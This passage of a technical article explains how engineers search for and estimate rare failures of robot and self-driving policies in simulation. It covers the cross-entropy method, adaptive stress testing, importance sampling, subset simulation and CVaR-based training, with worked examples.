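The top tenth of a normal distribution has a mean 1.755 standard deviations above the mean of the whole distribution, and its standard deviation is 0.411 times as large. Each step is therefore 0.411 times as long as the one before, and the mean can never pass 1.755 / (1 − 0.411) = 2.98 cm. The search reports no failure, and its scores get worse in every round and then level off, as they would if it had found the worst case. Ten rounds of 1,000 runs have about a 3% chance of including a failed grasp, almost all of it in the first round, while 10,000 offsets drawn at random would have a 27% chance.

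*The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial on a related algorithm, explains the mistake. Refitting measures the spread of the elites around their own mean, which always shrinks it in the direction of the search, whereas measuring it around the previous mean makes it grow. In the example, the standard deviation would rise from 1 to 1.8 cm after the first round, and about 11% of the next draws would fail.

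A simpler remedy is to set a minimum spread. If the standard deviation can't drop below 0.5 cm, the mean moves to 1.75, 2.63 and then 3.51 cm. The third round contains about three failed grasps in 1,000 runs, and the fourth about 160. *CEM-RL* (2018) instead adds a little extra variance at every refit. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows the effect of this extra variance in a small problem where the method searched for a good policy. The search reached the best values from all three starting points with the extra variance, but without it the spread collapsed and the search settled on a worse policy.

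Starting with a wider spread also helps, since the limit is always 2.98 times the starting spread. Here, 1.35 cm would be just enough, but engineers don't know in advance where failures begin. Restarting the search helps only if the starting mean or spread changes, since otherwise it would stall at 2.98 cm again. Restarts from different places can also reveal separate dangers, such as a grasp that fails when the glass is too far to the left. To handle several dangers at once, Moss (2020), in *Cross-Entropy Method Variants for Optimization*, replaced the single normal distribution with a mixture of them. Moss also fitted a surrogate to every run, including those the standard method discards. On artificial test problems, this version got stuck less often for the same number of runs.

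### Evolutionary search and the ANYbotics tests

Evolutionary search starts with a population of scenarios. It changes some at random, combines parts of others and carries the most dangerous results into the next round. It needs no probability distribution, and it can vary numerical values together with categories such as the shape of an obstacle. Corso and colleagues note that the method can be effective in very large search spaces but is not guaranteed to converge. The population may also fill with near-copies of one dangerous scenario.

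Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, used this kind of search to test ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial sites. They worked with ANYbotics, which makes the robot and employs two of the researchers, to adapt their tool Surrealist, originally a test generator for drones. They built five starting scenes by hand from boxes, cylinders and walls, and the robot had to walk ten metres through each. The search then changed the obstacles to reduce the smallest distance between them and the robot.

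In a pilot study, the search generated 429 tests for an experimental navigation program. The program completed 40.3% of them. In another 42.2%, a separate safety layer halted the robot because it predicted a collision, and in the rest the robot ran out of time. Gaps narrower than 1.5 metres caused both kinds of failure. Sometimes the robot kept going until the safety layer stopped it, and sometimes it avoided a gap that was wide enough and lost time looking for another route. The search rewarded only closeness to obstacles, so it found the overcautious runs by accident, but a search meant to train a cautious robot would have to look for them too.

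A second program completed 71.2% of the same tests, with safety stops in only 7.7%. Khatiri and colleagues then ran a new search against this program and generated 422 more tests. It completed 68.3% of these and had safety stops in 11.1%. In one scene with two boxes, safety stops rose from 0% to 8.3%. The old tests had therefore made the second program look somewhat safer than it was.

ANYbotics then used Surrealist for six months on five of its navigation programs. The results are confidential, so the public evidence from this period is a survey of eight engineers. They rated the realism and relevance of the tests at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and all eight called the tool effective or very effective at revealing unknown failures. Only three had used it themselves, and the others knew it from presentations and discussions. One engineer reported never having seen a failure that the tool had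 not already produced, but field tests of the company's released program revealed two new types of failure. The team then asked for help reproducing them in simulation.

The engineers' main reservations were that real obstacles are rarely as regular as boxes and cylinders, and that the simulation lacked moving obstacles and realistic sensor noise. Their favourable judgement of realism therefore applies to navigating around fixed objects. It gives little evidence of whether such a search could produce a believable person stepping in front of the robot.

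### Quality-diversity search

The cross-entropy method and evolutionary search tend to concentrate on the scenarios that score worst. If the table-clearing arm hits the hand hardest with its gripper, they may discard every scenario in which it hits the hand with its elbow. Quality-diversity search keeps both kinds of collision. Engineers first choose a few features that distinguish kinds of danger, such as the speed of the hand and the part of the arm that comes closest to it. They divide the possible combinations of these features into cells, and the algorithm stores the most dangerous scenario found so far for each cell.

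In each round, the algorithm picks a stored scenario, changes it slightly, runs the policy and works out which cell the result belongs to. It keeps the new scenario if that cell is empty or holds a less dangerous one. A scenario in which the elbow passes 3 cm from the hand therefore stays stored even when the search has found hundreds of gripper collisions. Later changes to that scenario may turn it into an elbow collision.

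This kind of search produces a collection of different failures, and Zhao and colleagues used one to find their varied training layouts. Its weakness is that it depends on choosing the right features. If no feature describes which part of the arm is closest, elbow and gripper collisions fall into the same cells, and the elbow collisions may be lost again. Adding features as a precaution quickly increases the number of cells. With ten slices per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million, most of which would stay empty after a realistic number of runs.

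### Adaptive stress testing

Many hazards unfold over time, such as a hand that hesitates, reaches and then pulls back. The searches described so far usually choose the whole movement before the run starts. Reinforcement learning can instead train an adversary, an algorithm that controls the disturbances, to choose each step in response to what the robot does. The policy being tested stays fixed while the adversary learns.

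Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions in which each choice affects the next state. The state s is the state of the simulator, including the robot. The action x is a disturbance, such as a movement of the hand or an error in a sensor. The simulator then computes the next state. Lee and colleagues define the adversary's reward as follows:

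| Moment in the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Every step before the end | log p(x \| s), the log-probability of the chosen disturbance in that state |
| End of a run with a failure | R_E, a fixed bonus |
| End of a run without a failure | −d, where d is how far the run stayed from a failure |

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one gives the adversary the highest reward. For example, suppose the arm hits the hand either after one sudden jerk with probability 0.001, or after three hesitations with probability 0.05 each. The log-probabilities are −6.9 for the jerk and −9.0 for the three hesitations together, so the jerk, which is eight times as likely, gives the higher reward. If the bonus is too small, a near miss made of ordinary movements could give a higher reward than a collision that requires an unusual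 one. The bonus is the same for a light touch and a crushing blow, so the search finds likely failures regardless of severity.

In the tests of ACAS X, the aircraft warning system, the adversary could not see the full state because the prototype was a compiled program that kept its internal workings hidden. Lee and colleagues let the adversary choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead. A seed determines the next "random" pilot commands, so repeating a series of seeds reproduces a flight exactly. The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the series it has tried as branches of a tree. From each state it either tries a new seed or follows the known seed with the highest value of

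Q(s, x) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Here x is a seed, Q is the average return after choosing it, N(s) counts visits to state s, and N(s, x) counts how often the search chose that seed there. The second term is large for seeds the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets its weight. The search can return to a promising branch, but it can't make a small change to a disturbance because neighbouring seeds can produce completely different commands.

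Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. They also found them in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. Plain random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near-collision, and the adversary then chose the pilots' commands, so the 18% is not a collision rate. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues can't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed it.

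Some of the failures pointed to a specific weakness. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, followed an instruction to climb and flew toward it. In several three-aircraft encounters, the warning systems exchanged conflicting messages and told all three crews to fly at the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures occurred only when a pilot swerved abruptly toward a passing aircraft. Earlier warnings might prevent some of these, but they would also produce more unnecessary alerts, so the designers had to weigh how likely such a manoeuvre was.

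Corso and colleagues warn that searching with reinforcement learning can take many simulation runs and that its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle. A simpler search is usually enough for a hazard described by three or four numbers.

Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems on the same seeds and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other does not. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and found 10 in which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 22 in which only the older warning system did. After retraining a robot, engineers could use the same comparison to search directly for scenarios that the old policy handled safely and the new one does not.

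## Estimating rare failure rates with importance sampling

A search shows that a robot can fail, but not how often it will in real use. Importance sampling also simulates mostly dangerous scenarios, but it reduces the weight of each failure according to how much the simulation exaggerated its frequency. This estimates the failure rate under the nominal distribution.

### Correcting for oversampled hazards

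Let p(x) be the nominal probability of scenario x, and let I(x) be 1 if the robot fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is P = Σ p(x)·I(x), summed over all scenarios. Engineers choose a second distribution q, called the proposal distribution, in which dangerous scenarios are common. They draw N scenarios from it, run them and calculate

P̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ I(xᵢ) · w(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

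The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. If a layout comes up 100 times as often in the simulator as at real tables, each failure in it counts as a hundredth of a failure.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions. The average contribution of a run is Σ q(x)·I(x)·p(x)/q(x). The q cancels, which leaves Σ p(x)·I(x) = P. This requires only that q(x) is above zero for every failing scenario that can really occur.

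A single estimate can still be far off. Its variance is

Var(P̂) = (1/N) · (E[I(x)·w(x)²] − P²)

where E is the average over scenarios drawn from q. Because the weights are squared, a few failures with very large weights can make the estimate useless. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, therefore warn that producing more failures does not by itself improve on plain simulation.

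The ideal proposal is q*(x) = I(x)·p(x)/P, the nominal distribution restricted to the failures. Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give P without error. But engineers would need to know in advance which scenarios fail, and the formula contains P, the number they are trying to find. Practical methods therefore choose a family of simple distributions and look for the member closest to q*, as *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) explains.

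### The misplaced glass again

In the earlier example of a search that stalls, the sideways offset of a glass followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cm, and the grasp failed when the offset exceeded 4 cm. The failure rate is P = 1 − Φ(4) ≈ 3.2 in 100,000, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z.

The relative error of an estimate is its standard deviation divided by P. For plain simulation it is √((1 − P)/(N·P)), so reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 3.2 million runs.

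Now suppose the engineers draw the offset from a normal distribution centred at 4 cm, with the same spread. Half of the grasps fail, and the weight simplifies to

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8−4x)

A failure at 4 cm counts as 0.00034 of a failure and one at 5 cm as 0.000006, because the larger offset is much rarer in real use. The average of I·w² is e¹⁶·(1 − Φ(8)) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, and P² is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁹. Subtracting P² from that average gives the variance of a single run, which is about 4.5 times P². Reaching a relative error of 10% therefore takes 4.5/0.1² = 450 runs.

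Importance sampling saves more runs as failures get rarer. If the grasp failed only at offsets above 5 cm, plain simulation would need about 350 million runs, while a proposal centred at 5 cm would need about 570. The saving also depends on where the proposal is centred. With the limit at 4 cm, a proposal centred at 6 cm makes 98% of the grasps fail but needs about 3,200 runs, because it rarely samples the offsets just above 4 cm that cause most real failures.

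### Finding a good proposal by search

Engineers usually don't know where failures begin, so they have to search for the proposal distribution. The cross-entropy method can find it if each refit uses importance weights. Each round still keeps the most dangerous tenth of the runs, the elites, but sets the new mean to their weighted average, Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Once more than a tenth of the runs fail, the algorithm refits the distribution one last time, using all the failures, and stops.

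The table shows the expected result for the glass when the standard deviation stays at 1 cm.

| Round | Mean of the proposal | Grasps that fail | Offset above which runs count as elites | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 1 in 32,000 | 1.28 cm | 1.76 cm |
| 2 | 1.76 cm | 1.2% | 3.04 cm | 3.32 cm |
| 3 | 3.32 cm | 25% | 4 cm | 4.23 cm |

The final proposal, centred at 4.23 cm, also needs about 450 runs for a relative error of 10%. With 1,000 runs in each search round, the whole procedure takes about 3,450 runs instead of 3.2 million. The mean settles at the average offset of real failures because of the weights, without which it would move further right with every additional round, toward offsets that almost never occur.

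Holding the proposal's standard deviation fixed is important here because real failures lie so close to the limit that a weighted refit would reduce it to about 0.2 cm. Offsets beyond about 5.5 cm would then be rarer in the proposal than in real use, and a failure at 6 cm would have a weight of over a million. For any standard deviation below about 0.7 cm, the variance of the estimate is infinite. Owen (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

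Kroese and colleagues tested the weighted search on a project with ten activities of random length, some of which had to wait for others. They estimated the probability that the project takes at least 20 times the average length of an activity. After five search rounds, a million runs gave an estimate of 1.72 in a million, with an estimated relative error of 2%. A million plain runs gave an estimate of 3 in a million, with an estimated relative error of 60%.

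### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids the need for a proposal formula by splitting one rare event into several common ones. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015), the starting point is a series of nested events F₁, F₂, …, each containing the next, that ends with the failure F:

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F | F_L)

For the glass, the algorithm first simulates 1,000 offsets drawn from the nominal distribution. About a tenth of them exceed 1.28 cm, which becomes the first threshold. The algorithm then adds 900 new offsets above 1.28 cm to the 100 or so it already has. A tenth of these exceed about 2.33 cm, which becomes the second threshold. Repeating this step gives thresholds of about 3.09 and 3.72 cm. Of the offsets above 3.72 cm, about 32% exceed 4 cm, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000. The whole procedure takes 4,600 runs.

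The difficult step is drawing new scenarios above a threshold in proportion to their natural probability. The algorithm starts from a scenario that already exceeds the threshold and changes each parameter slightly. It always accepts a change to a more probable value, and accepts a change to a less probable one with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the old value's. Then it runs the new scenario. If the result is still above the threshold, the algorithm adds the new scenario to the sample. Otherwise, it counts the old one again. Repeating this produces a chain of scenarios, each similar to the one before.

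Because of this similarity, the runs provide less information than independent ones would. In the glass example, the relative error would be about 20% at best, so importance sampling is more efficient when one number describes the hazard, while subset simulation is more useful when there are many. Zuev applied subset simulation to a sum of 1,000 random inputs, where it gave accurate estimates for probabilities below 1 in 100,000 and plain simulation with the same number of runs did not. In a problem with two inputs and a true probability of 1 in 10 billion, subset simulation gave an estimate of 1.58 in 10 billion from 9,100 runs.

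Engineers developed subset simulation to estimate the risk of earthquake damage to buildings and bridges. According to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016), the idea goes back to an older technique called importance splitting, and the standard algorithm is impractical when each run takes a lot of computing time. A few thousand runs are feasible for a simulated arm, but probably not for a detailed model of a deformable hand.

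### Driving tests with a few altered manoeuvres

Motorway traffic has too many variables for a simple proposal distribution, because dozens of vehicles within a few hundred metres each choose a manoeuvre every second. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) handles this by leaving nearly all of those variables unchanged. Most crashes involve only one or two vehicles for a short time, so changing one vehicle's behaviour at the right moment can be enough to produce a crash.

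They first built a nominal model from recorded driving in Michigan. It gives the probability of each of 33 manoeuvres (31 levels of acceleration or braking and two lane changes) in each traffic situation. Every simulated second, the program scores each manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle by multiplying two numbers, its nominal probability and the chance that it leads to a crash with the car under test. A simple stand-in model of that car supplies the second number. The program then picks the vehicle with the highest total score and draws its manoeuvre from

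q(u) = ε·p(u) + (1 − ε)·V(u)/C

Here V(u) is the score of manoeuvre u, C is the sum of that vehicle's scores, and ε is the share of ordinary behaviour in the mixture. All other vehicles follow the nominal model, and so does that vehicle if none of its manoeuvres is dangerous.

For example, suppose the only dangerous manoeuvre is to cut in front of the car, which drivers do with probability 0.001 in this situation. With ε = 0.5, the simulated vehicle cuts in about half the time, and the weight of that choice is 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. If it does something else, the weight is 2. The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at all such moments. Because ε is above zero, every manoeuvre possible in the nominal model can still occur, so the estimated crash rate is unbiased even if the stand-in model is poor, though the test then takes longer.

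The program altered less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the car. Feng and colleagues counted the 400-metre tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within ±30% at 90% confidence. The number fell from 44 million to 87,000 for one driving program, a factor of about 500, and from 141 million to 23,000 for a second, safer program, a factor of about 6,000.

### Learning when to create danger

In this method, hand-written rules set the probability that the chosen vehicle would behave dangerously. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set that probability at each moment, from 0.1% to 99.9%. The reward was zero for a run without a crash, and otherwise minus the product of two importance weights, one for the network's current choices and one for the rule used to collect the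 training data. Maximizing this reward minimizes the variance of the estimated crash rate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because dangerous moments are too rare in its data. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if nothing the surrounding vehicles do would change the expected outcome. They removed these states from the training data and connected the remaining ones, so that the learning signal from a crash passes directly back to the dangerous moments before it. They proved that this leaves the average learning update unchanged and does not make the updates noisier. In a simpler task, a network controlled eight vehicles and tried to make the car crash. The filter removed 99.3% of time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm made no progress with the full data.

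The training data also had to come from a fixed rule, which made the chosen vehicle behave dangerously 1% of the time. When the network collected data with its own current choices, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. This happened because the reward for a run without a crash is higher than for any crash. A network that stops producing the crashes with large weights therefore seems to improve, and those crashes no longer appear in its training data.

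On a simulated two-lane motorway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about 1 test in 300, compared with 1 in 6 million in nominal traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash. The number of tests needed fell from 190 million to 91,000, a factor of 2,100. The same traffic also worked for a second driving program without retraining, reducing the number of tests by a factor of about 1,000. Neither factor includes the computation used to train the network.

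The largest speed-ups come from tests of a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware. It drove among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 tests on one and 117 on the other. Nominal traffic would have required an estimated 20 million or more tests on each track, so the speed-up was about 100,000. But to keep the number of laps manageable, the team had replaced its data-based traffic model with a simpler one, a randomized version of standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes. In the 2021 study, one of these formulas, in its original form, had produced unrealistic speeds and distances. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the measured crash rate doesn't account for perception errors. The track tests therefore show that the method works with a physical car, but the crash rate they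 measured does not apply to real roads.

### When the estimate is confidently too low

Suppose the grasp also fails when the glass is more than 3 cm too far to the left. This happens about 1.35 times in 1,000, so the true failure rate is now 44 times as high. A proposal centred 4 cm to the right draws such an offset less than once in 500 billion runs. After 450 runs, the engineers would still report 3.2 failures in 100,000 with a relative error of about 10%. The estimator is still unbiased, because a failure on the left would have a weight of at least 485 million, but in practice the engineers would never draw one. The reported error is also wrong, because it reflects only the failures they drew.

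Arief and colleagues show that this can happen with the cross-entropy method and with splitting methods such as subset simulation, and that the usual statistical checks don't reveal it. Because subset simulation starts its chains from the most dangerous runs so far, a kind of failure that gives no warning in ordinary runs can disappear from the sample at the first threshold.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves exactly when the estimate converges to the true rate as failures become rarer or the number of parameters grows. The condition is that, for a typical failure in real use, w(x)/P becomes negligible compared with the number of runs. In the original example, w(x)/P is about 4 at an offset of 4.23 cm, so 450 runs are plenty. At an offset just beyond 3 cm to the left, it is about 350 billion. The condition explains the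 underestimate but can't be used to detect it, because checking the condition requires knowing where the real failures are.

Drawing some scenarios from the nominal distribution gives some protection. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that including the nominal distribution in the proposal limits how large the weights can get. The ε in the driving formula does this at each moment. If half of 10,000 runs came from the nominal distribution, about seven would fail on the left, each with a weight of about 2. Just one of these failures would raise the estimate from 3 to 23 in 100,000. But this protection only finds failures that plain simulation would also find. If the danger on the left occurred once in a million grasps, 5,000 nominal runs would almost certainly miss it.

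Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. They use the runs from a search to train a classifier that marks out a region containing all the failures, then build a proposal for that region. A weak classifier makes the region too large, so the bound is too high but still valid. The guarantee depends on a condition called orthogonal monotonicity, roughly that increasing a parameter never turns a failure back into a safe run. The condition fails for the glass that can be too far left or too far right, and would fail for many hazards around a robot arm.

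### Too many parameters

With many parameters, small errors in the proposal multiply. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that importance sampling needs roughly e^D runs, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ideal proposal from the one used. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it adds up across independent parameters. If the proposal for one normally distributed parameter is half a standard deviation off centre, D is 0.125 and e^D is 1.13, which hardly matters. If a hand path is described by 150 such parameters with the same error in each, D is 18.75 and e^D is about 140 million. A few runs then have almost all the weight in the estimate.

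An experiment by Kroese and colleagues shows that the estimated error can hide this. They estimated the chance that at least 48 of 80 random inputs equal 1, where each input is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The true value is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. A typical estimate from the weighted cross-entropy search was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 30%, which is more than five standard errors too low. Fitting the proposal to samples drawn from the ideal distribution with a Markov chain gave 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸ with an estimated relative error of 1%.

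The driving studies limit the problem by altering only a few manoeuvres, but the weights can still multiply to a large value. With ε = 0.5, ten dangerous moments at which the chosen vehicle happens to behave normally give a run a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A trained network can avoid this by keeping the probability of danger near zero until a moment when it matters. The same products of weights appear when engineers use importance weights to train the policy itself.

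### A precise answer for the wrong world

The failure rate also depends on the nominal distribution, and more runs can't correct a mistake in it. If the standard deviation of the glass's offset is 1.2 cm instead of 1 cm, the grasp fails 43 times in 100,000, about 14 times as often as estimated. If the standard deviation is 0.8 cm, failures are about 110 times rarer than estimated. Engineers could easily be wrong by 20% about how accurately people put down glasses, and that error matters far more here than the 10% sampling error.

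Engineers who have to guess the distribution, as in homes and factories, can test several guesses without new runs. Whether a grasp fails at a given offset doesn't depend on how common that offset is, so they can keep the results of the 450 runs and recalculate only the weights for each assumed distribution. This works as long as the proposal covers the likely failures under all of them. After retraining the robot, they have to run the new policy, and its failures may lie at offsets that the old proposal rarely generates.

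## Training on rare events that are sampled more often than they occur

The importance weights that correct an estimated failure rate can also correct the training of a policy. The robot then learns from many hazards but still optimizes for the real mix of scenarios. Without the weights, it learns to act as if hazards were common. Some engineers will want this, but leaving out the weights changes what the robot is trained to do as well as how fast it learns.

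### Why rare failures teach slowly

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average return J fastest. That direction is the gradient

∇J = E[(G − b) · ∇log π(run)]

Here G is the return of a run, π(run) is the probability that the policy takes the actions in that run, and b is a baseline, usually the average return. The update makes a run's actions more probable if its return is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The algorithm can't compute the average E exactly, so it estimates it from a batch of simulated runs.

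Suppose a jug hides a person's hand from the robot's camera in 1 run out of 1,000. The arm can take a direct path or a detour, and it currently takes each half the time. Taking the direct path when the hand is there lowers the return by 10 points. Otherwise the two paths are equally good, but every return varies by one point up or down for unrelated reasons, such as how quickly the gripper closes. Training adjusts a single parameter that controls how likely the arm is to take the detour.

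An ordinary run then contributes +½ or −½ to the gradient, by chance. A run with a hidden hand contributes 2.5 on average, in favour of the detour. Since only 1 run in 1,000 has a hidden hand, the true gradient is 0.0025, about 200 times smaller than the typical noise in one run. Estimating the gradient for one small update with a relative error of 50% takes about 168,000 runs. If the hidden hand were ten times rarer, it would take 16 million.

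Liu and Feng prove a general version of this argument. They divide the data into ordinary events and critical events, which occur with probability ρ. If the ordinary events' contributions to the gradient average zero, an algorithm can ignore them and still get the right gradient on average. Let Y be the contribution of one run and μ its average. With all the data, the variance is E[Y²] − μ². If Y² has the same average in critical and ordinary events, ignoring the ordinary ones reduces the variance to ρ·E[Y²] − μ², which is at most ρ times the original. For critical events with a probability of one in a million, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

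Liu and Feng define rarity as −log₁₀ ρ, so when they describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, the ratio is simply 1/ρ. In the jug example, the signal shrinks as the hazard gets rarer, while the noise hardly changes. The 2022 preprint of their paper makes this clearer by also expressing the problem as a falling signal-to-noise ratio.

### Oversampling with weights

Engineers can place the hidden hand in half of the simulated runs and correct for it with importance weights. Each run with a hidden hand then counts as 0.002 of a run, and each ordinary run as 1.998. The table shows how many runs it takes to reach a relative error of 50%, for the original penalty of 10 points and for a penalty of 1,000.

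| Runs in the simulator | Runs used for the gradient | Needed with penalty 10 | Needed with penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden hand in 1 of 1,000 | All | 168,000 | 8,000 |
| Hidden hand in 1 of 1,000 | Only those with a hidden hand | 8,200 | 8,000 |
| Hidden hand in half, weighted | All | 320,000 | 44 |
| Hidden hand in half, weighted | Only those with a hidden hand | 12 | 12 |

With the large penalty, most of the noise comes from how few hidden hands a batch contains, and weighted oversampling removes that noise. With the small penalty, most of it comes from the ordinary runs, so oversampling adds noise by leaving fewer of them and giving each more weight. Even the best possible share of hidden hands would reduce the number of runs needed by only about 4%. Ignoring the ordinary runs helps by a factor of about 20, rather than the 1,000 in Liu and Feng's theorem, because runs with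 a hidden hand have much larger squared contributions. The theorem assumes contributions of equal size, which Liu and Feng expect to hold best at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

Ignoring ordinary runs is also risky because the robot learns its task from them. Suppose the detour takes longer and lowers the score by 0.01 points in every run. The ordinary runs now contribute −0.0025 on average, which cancels the +0.0025 from the hidden hands. The correct gradient is zero, but an algorithm that ignores the ordinary runs would still push the policy toward the detour. Liu and Feng allow ordinary events to contribute, provided they contribute far less than critical events. That condition is plausible when the algorithm is training simulated traffic to cause crashes, since most moments of ordinary driving are irrelevant to that goal, but it is less plausible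 for a robot that also has to clear the table.

The multiplying weights that can make a failure-rate estimate unreliable also destabilize training, since a run with a weight of 1,000 can influence an update as much as hundreds of other runs combined. Capping the weights makes training steadier but brings back some bias. The cap makes the policy more cautious than intended if the heaviest runs are those in which a simulated person happened to behave normally, and less cautious if they are failures that the proposal distribution rarely produces.

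### Oversampling without weights

Without weights, the policy is trained as if the jug hid a hand in half of all runs. Avoiding a 10-point loss that often makes the detour worth taking if the detour itself takes less than 5 points off the score per run. If the jug hides a hand in only 1 run in 1,000, that limit falls to 0.01 points. Leaving out the weights therefore has the same effect as raising the collision penalty from 10 to 5,000.

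This may be an improvement. If the robot earns one point for each dish it puts on the tray, a penalty of 10 means it should accept a collision to save eleven dishes. Few engineers would defend that trade, and many probably chose the penalty without working out what it implied. But 5,000 is no better justified if it only reflects how often the search happened to produce hidden hands.

Engineers can instead decide how many dishes they would give up to prevent one collision, and calculate the share of hazards from that. If they would give up 1,000, the detour is worth up to one point per run, and the hidden hand should appear in 10% of the training runs. Raising the penalty to 1,000 and leaving the hazard at its real frequency would give the same objective, but the table shows that this would take thousands of runs per update. Engineers could also combine the higher penalty with weighted oversampling,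 because they can choose the objective and the sampling separately.

The share of hazards in training matters most for dangers that the robot can't detect in time, such as the hand behind the jug or a glass that turns out to be slippery. If the camera can see the hand, the policy can take the detour only when the hand is there, and the best action in each scenario is the same however often that scenario occurs. Oversampling visible hazards therefore mainly makes the policy learn faster. In practice, the share also matters somewhat for visible hazards, because a neural network applies what it has learned to scenarios that merely look similar and may start avoiding every jug.

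A simulator with unrealistic behaviour can accidentally change how often hazards appear in training. In their preprint, Liu and Feng warn that overestimating how often other road users behave dangerously leads to overly conservative driving, while underestimating it leads to unexpected failures. Training on oversampled hazards without reweighting them also makes a policy overly conservative, but engineers can control how much.

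### Conditional value at risk

Engineers can also build caution into the training objective without deciding in advance which scenarios are hazardous. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. With α = 5%, training maximizes the average return over the worst 5% of runs. CVaR equals the ordinary average when α = 100% and approaches the single worst outcome as α approaches zero.

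For example, suppose engineers simulate 100 runs each of two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | +10 (95 runs), −20 (4 runs), −100 (1 run) | +7 (99 runs), −20 (1 run) |
| Mean | 7.7 | 6.73 |
| Worst five runs | −100, −20, −20, −20, −20 | −20, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| 5% CVaR | −36 | 1.6 |

A, which is faster in ordinary runs, has the better mean, and B has the better 5% CVaR. In this example, B has the better CVaR for any α below about 68%, so even a mild aversion to bad runs changes the choice from A to B.

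CVaR is closely related to oversampling. Give each of the N runs a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1/α, with the weights averaging 1, and choose the weights that make the policy look as bad as possible:

CVaR_α = min over w of (1/N) · Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

At α = 5%, the limit is 20. The average is lowest when each of the five worst runs gets a weight of 20, which leaves none for the other 95. For policy A, this gives (20/100) · (−180) = −36, the same value as before. A policy with a good 5% CVaR therefore still does well on average if its bad runs are up to 20 times as common as the engineers assumed.

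This makes CVaR useful where the nominal distribution is a guess. The earlier guesses about how often people rest a hand behind a glass differ by a factor of fifty, and covering that gap requires an α of 2%. However, the weights apply to whole runs, so CVaR also exaggerates bad luck within a scenario, such as a grip that slips by chance.

The limit on the weights also restricts how much CVaR can reduce very rare harm. In the earlier example, an arm hit a hand in 1 of 10,000 runs. Preventing the collisions added only 0.001 points per run on average, too little to justify a safer path that lost 0.01. Under a 5% CVaR, preventing them is worth up to 20 times as much, or 0.02 points, so the safer path scores higher. But if the collisions occurred in fewer than 1 in 20,000 runs, the faster path would score higher again. Most of the worst 5% of runs would then be slow or clumsy, and training would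 mainly improve those.

### Training on the worst runs

Glassner, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*, used CVaR to train a driving network by imitation. The network, built at General Motors Israel, predicts the path a car should follow from a camera image and the car's state. Most motorway driving is straight ahead, so a network trained to minimize its average error can do badly in curves and when overtaking. For each batch, the team computed the network's error on every example and updated the network using only the fraction α with the largest errors.

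They report that this traded some performance in common situations for safer behaviour in rare ones. The complete system drove for more than ten hours without a collision in TORCS, a racing simulator, but it had several other new components, so this result does not show how much CVaR contributed. A large prediction error also does not always mean danger. If some recorded drivers overtake on the left and others on the right, the network may have a large error on both, although both are safe. Glassner and colleagues dealt with this separately, by letting the network predict several possible paths.

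In reinforcement learning, the corresponding gradient is

∇CVaR_α = E[(G − ν) · ∇log π(run) | G ≤ ν]

where ν is the return that separates the worst fraction α from the other runs. At α = 5%, a batch of 1,000 runs leaves only 50 to learn from. If the runs are otherwise similar, the estimate is about 4.5 times as noisy as one that uses all 1,000.

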